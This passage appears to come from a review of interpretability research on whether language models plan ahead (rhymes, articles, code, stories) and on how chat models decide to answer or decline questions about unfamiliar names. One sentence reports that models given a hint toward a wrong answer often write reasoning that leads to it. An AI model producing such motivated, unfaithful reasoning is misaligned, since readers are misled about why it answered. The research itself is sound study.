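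Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning differently and found little of it. For each couplet, they collected two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while they steered the model toward a new rhyme. They removed the last word from both and had the model complete them, still steering toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there than in the normal line, but it succeeded about equally often in both. Steering did change the words before the rhyme, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them sooner than ordinary random sampling did, but the new words did not suit the new rhyme any better.

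Both studies included Qwen3 models, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. The tests also measure different things. In the regeneration test, nothing pushes the model to rhyme, so even a slight preference in the wording can show up. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model is pushed toward the new rhyme whichever line it completes, which could hide a small advantage of the steered line. Their set of rhyme features may also have been incomplete, since they describe their rule for finding these features as catching only a moderate share. Most plausibly, the wording in Qwen3 leans slightly toward the rhyme, but not enough to help much.

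This reading fits the mechanism traced in Qwen3 on couplets such as "Fury burns where calm once stayed / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The rhyme has little influence on how the model begins the second line. About halfway through, features for "near the end of a line" become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads then copy the rhyme features from there into the second line, where these features eventually promote a rhyming word.

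Interventions provided evidence for these steps. When the researchers suppressed the near-the-end features, models above 0.6B rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had originally rhymed correctly. Activating the same features early in the second line made the rhyme come more than two tokens too soon and sometimes produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

A model that looks back only a few words before the end of a line can still prepare those last words. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific rhyming word that were active shortly before it, such as a feature for "night" that was active before "in the night". They treat these as possible cases of local planning over a short phrase.

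Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma2 9B. Most of the effect of steering passed through two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second. In four couplets, copying only these heads' outputs from the steered run recovered 59% to 93% of the change in the model's preference. In one of them, the preferred continuation of "And stood for years, enduring" changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". The rhyme influenced a few of the words before it, so the plan was much shorter than the one behind "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

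### Information that most models do not use

Ma and Rui compared probing and patching to find out whether information about the rhyme is present at the line break, and whether the model uses it there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3 (0.6B to 32B), Gemma-3 (1B to 27B) and Llama-3 (1B to 70B) families.

**Probing.** As a baseline, Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict later words in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, these did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. They then trained probes to predict the rhyming word that the model would go on to write. This word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the baseline. They also did much better than probes at the tokens after the line break. The model therefore does not gradually build up the rhyme as it writes, at least not in a form that a linear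 probe can detect.

Ma and Rui compared models by measuring how much more accurate a probe at the line break was than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the largest gap was not clearly different from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. From the probes alone, one might have concluded that planning emerges in any sufficiently large model.

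A less interesting explanation is that attention heads may routinely copy information about the rhyming word to the line break right after it, without any later part of the model using that information.

Ma and Rui then patched activations between pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran the model on the first version but replaced the activation at one position with the one from the second. If the model's line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear", the patch had switched the rhyme. They did this at every layer for five pairs, with 20 sampled lines per pair.

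In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it switched the rhyme in 63% of the lines. Ma and Rui call this a handoff because the position that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word was effective throughout, while patching the line break did almost nothing at any layer.

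One might object that the information at the line break is spread over many layers, so that replacing a single layer is too weak. Ma and Rui also replaced all layers at once, with the following results for some of the models:

| Model | Rhyme switched by patching the last word | Rhyme switched by patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
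| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The contrast is too large to be noise. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but replacing all of it does not change the rhyme. They evidently get the rhyme from the last word of the first line, much as Hanna and Ameisen describe for the smaller Qwen3 models.

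Steering gave similar results. Ma and Rui steered at the line break with a difference in means computed from 100 lines per rhyme sound. This switched the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but hardly ever in the other two large models. To check the patches at the last word, they inserted zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather instead. Both produced the other rhyme at a negligible rate at most, so the original patches do not work just by disrupting the model.

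The researchers next looked for the components that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. No single attention head had a measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. The top three each direct at least 95% of their attention there, but patching them together did almost nothing. Patching the top five switched the rhyme in 46% of the lines.

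That test replaces everything the heads write at the line break, including anything unrelated to the last word. Ma and Rui used path patching to isolate the route from the last word through the five heads to the line break. Patching only this route switched the rhyme in 57% of the lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, just before the line break starts to determine the rhyme. Patching random sets of heads never switched the rhyme, and neither did patching the MLP layers at the line break. Adding more heads did not raise the rate, and with fifteen heads it fell to 32%.

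This is strong evidence of a handoff in one model, but the exact numbers are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of prompts. At layer 33, the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Other rhyme sounds, which Ma and Rui did not test, might also involve different heads from these five.

Despite the handoff, Gemma-3-27B does not need the line break to rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. It still rhymed well when they blocked either one, and failed only when they blocked both. The line break is sufficient to switch the rhyme in most cases, but the model can use the last word instead. The regeneration scores were highest when they blocked neither, which suggests that both contribute to the wording of the line.

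Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their patches test forward planning but not backward planning, the rhyme's influence on the wording before it. Maar and colleagues again provide the best evidence on backward planning. When they steered Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B at the line break, the backward planning scores were similar to those from steering at the last word. Together, the two studies make a good case that Gemma3 27B carries the rhyme sound to the line break and that the sound influences the line.

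### Models with fewer than three billion parameters

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for sparse autoencoder features that represent "habit" early in the line. They counted such features as a plan only if suppressing them changed the next word, changed at least one of the words in between, and removed "habit" from the output. No features met these criteria at any point in the line. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where features for the sound combined with features for compulsion, such as "had to grab". They conclude that the model improvised, though this result comes from a single couplet.

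*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is a larger test of small models, covering four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin used openly available cross-layer transcoders to repeat the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues moved their intervention from token to token. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position, but in nearly every case this was the last token before the rhyming word. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

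In these first experiments, the prompt already contained the fourth line of a poem except for its last word, so the model had no line left to plan. Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break and steered there while the models wrote the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which ends on the sound needed for the poem's rhyme, not the sound of the injected word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, an injected word usually appeared at the end of the line.

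With steering, the number of lines ending in a word from the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these lines both began and ended with "around". Among lines in which the injected word did not appear before the last word, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it. Jacopin chose this correction after seeing the results, but it seems right, since a model that repeats an inserted word has not planned a rhyme.

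These experiments still depended on finding the right features, so Jacopin also patched the line break without a transcoder. The prompts were pairs of poems identical up to the last word of the third line. Replacing the activations at the line break in every layer of Gemma 2 2B moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. This difference could easily be chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the paired poems, so they contained some information about how the third line ended, but the model made no detectable use of it for the rhyme.

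Jacopin reasonably describes the result as a failure to find a plan, not as proof that none exists. The patching test covers only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to be tested. The result agrees with Ma and Rui's results for other small models, where changing the activations at the line break also hardly changed the rhymes.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

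Model size alone cannot explain which models plan at the line break. Within the Gemma-3 family, the effect is absent at 12B and strong at 27B, but Gemma2 9B shows it and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Something in the architecture or training of the Gemma models may matter, though Ma and Rui leave open what it is. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them. This difference alone cannot explain the effect, however, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them.

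Jacopin tested one important difference in prompt design by moving the end of the prompt from just before the rhyme to the line break, and the rhyme still did not change. Nainani and colleagues used nearly the same prompt as Lindsey and colleagues and also found no plan. Other differences are harder to remove. Jacopin's base models never rhymed on bare prompts and needed several rhyming lines as a lead-in, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku needed only the first line of a couplet. Such lead-ins could encourage a model to copy a pattern instead of planning, but these experiments do not show whether they do.

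**Choice of features.** Lindsey and colleagues started from a word the model had written and traced it back to features at the line break. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for the open transcoders and instead searched for features that promote rhyming words. This search favours features that make a model say a word immediately, which may be why "around" came first in the line. The features Jacopin suppressed were not active at the position where steering worked, so the experiment, unlike the one on "rabbit", did not remove an existing plan.

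Patching avoids this problem because it replaces the whole activation. It gave the same negative result in Gemma 2 2B, so a poor choice of features is unlikely to explain the result in that model. A poor choice of features could still explain why Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word in half of the poems. A patch at the line break could test those poems without relying on transcoder features, but only Anthropic has the access to run it.

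Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from what each counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count control of the rhyme from the last word as forward planning, but Ma and Rui do not count it as planning at the line break. Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 models, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site at the line break in only one of 14. Where their models overlap, the measurements agree that the last word controls the rhyme in almost every model and that the line break does so in Gemma-3-27B.

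Nainani and colleagues' definition is the strictest because it requires a representation of the exact word. A model that prepared for any word ending in the right sound could pass the regeneration test but fail theirs. Their stricter standard is the right one for claiming that a model has chosen its rhyme in advance, and the "rabbit" experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to meeting it. The results for Gemma-3-27B support a weaker claim, that the model has the sound ready at the line break but usually has not chosen the word.

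The disagreement about backward planning in Qwen3 is partly about definitions, but the two groups also used different tests of whether the earlier words make the rhyme more likely, and they got different answers. Running both tests on the same couplets would show whether the regeneration test is more sensitive or whether the two steering methods change the lines differently.

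## Do models plan outside poetry?

A researcher studying rhyming couplets knows roughly which later word to look for and where it will appear. In most other writing, the researcher knows neither, so Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict features of a whole response from a model's activations at the end of the prompt in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*.

### The animal in the story

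In one of the six tasks Dong and colleagues studied, the prompt gave the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Before the model had written anything, an MLP probe predicted which of four animals would appear with accuracy well above chance. Other probes predicted the length of a response, the number of steps in a maths solution, and the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Probes also beat the baseline on datasets not used to train them. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their response in advance, but they leave open whether the probed representations influence what the model writes.

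That conclusion is too strong. In these experiments the models always chose the most likely token, so the prompt determined the response, and any feature of the response could in principle be predicted from the prompt. A hard maths problem takes more steps to solve, so a probe that predicts the number of steps might be detecting only the problem's difficulty. A story set by a pond is more likely to feature a frog than a monkey, whether or not the model has already chosen an animal.

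Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal case with activation patching. They first repeated the probing on 1,000 stories. On Llama-3-8B, the probes reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Random guessing would give about 0.25. They then paired prompts that had led to different animals. While the model continued the first prompt, they replaced the activations at that prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from the second. If the animal depended on the information the probe had detected there, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in under 10% of cases in every model they tested, and the original animal stayed in over 70% of cases.

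The patch covered every layer, so the result shows that the activations at the last token do not usually determine the animal by themselves. A plan could still be spread over several positions, because the earlier tokens of the prompt kept their original activations and the model could attend to them. Gemma3 27B has this kind of backup for rhymes, since it can get the sound from either the last word of a line or the line break. Patching more positions would test for a spread-out plan, but the more positions a researcher replaces, the closer the test comes to swapping the prompts.

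Hanna and Ameisen still doubt that there is a plan, because the words before the animal rarely lead up to it. In one continuation, "As they worked, a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the description would fit many other animals. Most likely, the model chooses an animal when it reaches that word, and the probe detects the parts of the story that make some animals more likely than others.

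### "An" before "accountant"

Grammar allows a cleaner test, because some words have to agree with a word that comes later. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 models correctly chose "a" or "an" after 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All the models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion was right more than 80% of the time.

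In the 14B model's attribution graph for the sentence about financial records, the description activates features for "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an". To test such features in the original models, the researchers selected those that were active on "is" and either promoted the upcoming noun or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the default. As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them did not help.

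An "accountant" feature might instead raise the logit for "an" directly, because the vector it writes happens to resemble the output vector for "an". To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only direct effects. The effects were much weaker, and boosting did harm about as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, which is consistent with the graph.

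A further objection, that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, is much less plausible for the second task, in which a model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb, and changing the features for the coming number affected the choice of "is". Smaller models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could subtract but did not use the result to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these small models still gave the right number. The 14B and 32B models often changed the number to fit the verb, for example writing "1" after "is", so the number could evidently still change.

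The mechanism did not carry over to every language. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models were right on at most 60% of the nouns that take "la". Few features for the upcoming noun were active, and changing them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, swapping the features for the upcoming noun produced the matching measure word in up to 52% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common and simple cases.

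Maar and colleagues found a similar effect on articles in all 23 of their models. They asked questions that suggest an answer such as "an eye" or "a heart", and used a difference in means to steer at a single token near the end of the question. Steering toward "heart" made that answer more common and shifted the article from "an" to "a". This is good evidence that the article depends on the expected noun, but weaker evidence that the model has already chosen the noun at the end of the question, because a model that works out the answer only when it needs an article would react the same way. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other recovered only part of that other noun's usual frequency. The researchers think the plan is probably distributed over several positions and layers, which is also the main possibility left open for the animals.

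They also tried the verb task on Gemma3 27B, with questions whose answer was either 1 or 3. The results are mixed:

| Original answer | Steered toward | New verb | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

In the first row, the verb often changed but the number never did, so the steering did not simply replace a plan. In the second row, both changed in a few cases. Adding "is" to the prompt never made the model answer "1", so the changed verb cannot explain the changed numbers. However, the model switched to "is" 93% of the time on one question, and with about ten test questions, that question alone could account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

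### Planning and improvisation in code

Articles and verbs come just before the word they agree with, but code can involve longer preparation. Nainani and colleagues looked for such preparation in code using the same strict criteria they applied to the carrot couplet. They call it improvisation if a feature for a later token matters only right before that token appears. They draw no conclusion if the token is already in the prompt or if the intervention produces nonsense.

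They applied this to 60 simple Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solves. The method classified only 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, the model had to build the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just before it wrote "digits", a feature in layer 17 promoted "sort", which the model needed for its next step. With that feature suppressed, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list, and failed the tests.

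Other examples are less convincing. One task asks for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The researchers trace the plan for the "2" in this formula to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the task description. These tasks usually put "find" before the name of the thing to compute. Activations at "find" cannot depend on later words, so they could not contain a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature made the model write a faulty recursive function, but perhaps by disturbing something more general. A feature also passes the first criterion if the later token is among the top few it promotes, and the researchers found some features whose other top tokens were unrelated to the task.

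The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it gave the right formula. They suggest that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans and does not create the ability to plan. This is plausible, but the planning tasks may have been harder, and 13 tasks are too few to tell.

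### Plan or by-product?

Information about later words can also arise without planning. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this is also useful later. For example, information that a story is set by a pond helps predict both the next word and the name of an animal ten words later.

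Training can reward both. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the model's weights used at position $i$, the gradient that updates the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction made at the same position. The terms with $j > i$ encourage pre-caching, because they reinforce computation at position $i$ that helps later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the $j > i$ terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the model became.

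The first experiment used an artificial task that is very hard without pre-caching. The model reads a series of numbers and usually has to return the current one, but sometimes it must return the sum of the sines of the previous ten. Computing each sine when its number appears is far easier than computing all ten at once. When the model had to return the sum 30% of the time, ordinary training reduced the error to 0.003, while myopic training left it at 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache. On ordinary text, however, a small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a small difference compared with the loss of 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier tokens. In the Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with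 model size.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so pre-caching seems to matter for coherent stories but not for simple syntax.

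They also studied Gemma 2 2B, which they could not retrain. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they removed it at a position $i$ and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for token $j$. A high $Q$ means that the feature mainly affects later tokens, as a pre-cached feature should. Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. If pre-caching explained why later tokens are predictable, the map should rely most on features with a high $Q$. Instead, the map's reliance on a feature was negatively correlated with $Q$, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

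This result is good evidence about what such predictors usually pick up, and it fits the animal result well. It is weaker evidence against planning in general, because an average over thousands of features and ordinary text could easily miss a few features that matter only in special cases, and because small Gemma models show no sign of planning a rhyme at the line break either.

The by-product account is also consistent with the results on "a" and "an". A representation of "accountant" helps to choose "an", so ordinary next-token training rewards it directly and pre-caching isn't needed to explain it. Choosing "an" this way still counts as backward planning. The rhyme sound that Ma and Rui found at the line break in Gemma-3-27B is a better candidate for pre-caching, since it probably helps very little with the first word of the next line.

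### Longer plans and written reasoning

How far ahead a model represents its output seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on an artificial grammar with models trained to find paths. It reports that activations before the first output token were informative mainly about the next few tokens in the grammar models, but remained informative much further ahead in the path-finding models. These findings are correlations, so they have the same weakness as the probes for animals.

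Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) did test interventions on a longer task in *ChainSearch*. They trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing out a search, including dead ends and backtracking. Linear probes could detect whether the search was on the right track, but here too, decoding a property did not give reliable control over the output. No direction they found, whether from probes, differences in means or direct optimisation, consistently improved the reasoning when they steered with it. Larger models might behave differently.

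A model that writes out its reasoning can also keep its plan in the text. Researchers can test whether the model uses that plan by editing the text, much as they would patch an activation. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does this with models that reason in writing before a decision such as turning right. Replacing only the reasoning changed the decisions. The effect was about as large when the new reasoning was plausible but wrong, which is evidence that the models follow the reasoning's conclusion and do not just copy direction words.

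Experiments that edit a model's reasoning need a control for format. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to join a conversation, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change their behaviour. The content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect compared with neutral filler text.

A model's written reasoning may also follow from an answer it already represents. Maar and colleagues cite earlier findings that, when a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write an argument that leads to it. They regard this as planning, since the answer shapes the steps before it. But the rules of Nainani and colleagues would leave this case undecided, because the hinted answer is already in the prompt and the model may be using the hint as it writes, with no separate plan.

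## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

Training on ordinary text rewards a language model for continuing any sentence plausibly, even one about a person it has no information on. Developers later train chat models to decline questions they cannot answer, but the models still answer many of them. According to one account, a chat model declines by default unless it recognises a name in the question. This could explain why models invent facts about people whose names they recognise, but not why they sometimes give a wrong answer when they have the right fact.

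### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to whether a model can recall facts about a name. They had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between and scored each feature $j$ by

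$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f_j$ is the share of names of that kind on which the feature is active at the name's last token. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Since a feature could score well just by responding to famous athletes, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They chose an unknown-name feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

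The chosen features react to small changes in a name. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan". The same happens with the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the 2B model on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined some of them. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline almost all of them, while adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly fewer than without steering. The model normally declines to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer when the known-name direction was added. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the base model, so fine-tuning probably taught the chat model to use a distinction that the base model already represented.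 Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself. Steering this strong can show that a direction is able to make the model decline, but not that it normally does. The researchers got better evidence by changing the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. The model then declined far less often.

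The researchers also used activation patching to study how the model recalls facts, copying activations from prompts about known names into prompts about unknown ones. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even when the name was known, and adding the known-name direction increased it. The unknown-name direction may therefore interfere with retrieving facts as well as make the model more likely to decline to answer. These effects are separate because a model can fail to retrieve any facts and still guess an answer.

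### A default tendency to decline

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how features of this kind affect Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. The model had completed a plain sentence about the invented athlete Michael Batkin with "Pickleball", but when asked for his sport in a chat, it apologised and declined to answer. In the graph for the chat, features related to sports promote naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology and has the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that are active on any chat prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues consider declining the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" features further.

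When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball". An ordinary attribution graph would leave out inactive features, so the researchers traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features rather than to the answer. Features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

The same mechanism could explain a real mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to name one. Several "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough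 to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model could not recall a paper he wrote. A famous deep learning paper was then a reasonable guess.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features during the model's run:

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
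| Batson's paper | Activate "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |

The Karpathy result is the most useful because the experiment starts from an error the model made on its own and removes features that were already active.

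### How complete is this circuit?

If the "unknown name" features controlled the decision, activating them should have made the model decline to name Jordan's sport, but it did not decline. The features for Jordan may have stayed active and kept suppressing the "can't answer" group. In that case the graph is right about the connections, but unfamiliarity is only one of several influences on the decision. Another possibility is that the transcoder captured only part of how the model represents an unfamiliar name. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

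A bigger problem is that Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their natural activations to get interesting effects. If these features were the whole mechanism, changing them by about as much as they differ between the Batkin and Jordan prompts should have been enough. Much of the decision must therefore depend on something else, such as features the transcoder missed or computations inside attention. The researchers also conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The results support the claim that recognising a name can keep Claude 3.5 Haiku from declining to answer, but not that this is the main reason it answers.

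Ferrando and colleagues got an apparently opposite result, since steering with their unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. But they measured this on names the model did not know, where the steering did not have to overcome recognition. They published only one example of it also working on a famous player.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, had less success with the same chat model. A linear probe perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. A sparse autoencoder feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not change how often the model declined to answer. Steering with the difference in means between the two kinds of question made it decline less often.

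The difference in layer may explain the contrast. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), an audit of the features that Ferrando and colleagues used for steering, finds those features in layers 13 and 15. Two of the heads that retrieve facts in this model are in layers 18 and 20, so a change in layer 22 comes too late to affect them. At layer 22, the feature may only record that the name is unfamiliar.

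### Does every model decline by default?

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model declined 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, while a Qwen model declined 1.7%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures whether models recognise people's names, also reports that some models respond that they do not know a person, while others always produce a confident biography. Chat models therefore do not all decline by default, and whether one does presumably depends on its fine-tuning.

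The ability to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones seems more general. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that the familiarity of athletes, cities, writers and musicians could be read from the activations of all four models tested. A model that rarely declines to answer may well represent a name as unfamiliar, even though this has little effect on its answer.

The broadest search for the components behind the decision covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, they measured

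$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

where $z_{\text{decline}}$ is the highest logit among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know", and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest among all other tokens. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On average, $\Delta$ was lower for unanswerable questions, but it still favoured answering for 27% of them.

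To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and MLP an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a penalty pushed every gate open or, in a separate run, closed. A median of 5.2% of the components had gates that resisted the penalty. Some of these components promote answering and are mostly in earlier layers. The others promote declining, but they act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

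Amplifying the components by up to three times had the effects their labels suggest. Removing the components labelled as promoting declining also had the expected effect, flipping 17.1% of decisions from declining to answering and 7.8% the other way. But removing the components labelled as promoting answers also made the models answer more often, flipping 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and 3.4% the other way. The gates select components by how differently they affect answerable and unanswerable questions, so some of those labelled as promoting answers probably help the model distinguish the two kinds of question.

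This order, in which the model first favours answering and only later corrects towards declining, looks like the reverse of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two findings may still be compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues traced the build-up through each component's direct contribution to the output logits. A middle-layer feature that favours declining by activating later features would show little effect on this measure until those later features act. The study's questions also test something other than name recognition. "What will happen in 2090?" contains no unfamiliar name, and a question about someone famous can come with a passage that lacks the answer.

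None of these studies replicates the whole circuit that Lindsey and colleagues described. The evidence for that circuit still comes from a handful of prompts to a single model, while the larger tests cover other components or other kinds of question.

### Retrieving the wrong fact

Recognising a name may explain why a model answers, but not why it gives one wrong answer instead of another. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which factual recall fails in three older models. They applied the unembedding to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to see which words each output promoted. If the right answer never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary, they concluded that the model had failed to retrieve the fact. If it did at some layer, they concluded that later attention layers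 had failed to select the retrieved fact.

Failures to select the answer made up 77.9% of the errors in Llama-2, 69.8% in Pythia and 32.7% in GPT-J. These figures probably overstate how often the models had the fact available. In Llama-2, the top 1% contains 320 tokens, so the right answer could count as retrieved even with hundreds of other tokens ranked above it.

Yu and colleagues supported the division with activation patching. They added random noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer, and swapped activations between the noisy and original runs. Early MLPs had the largest effects on errors where the fact was missing, and later attention layers on errors where it was present. However, Zhang and Nanda showed that noise can disrupt a mechanism as well as change its input, so patching between naturally worded prompts would be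 a stronger test.

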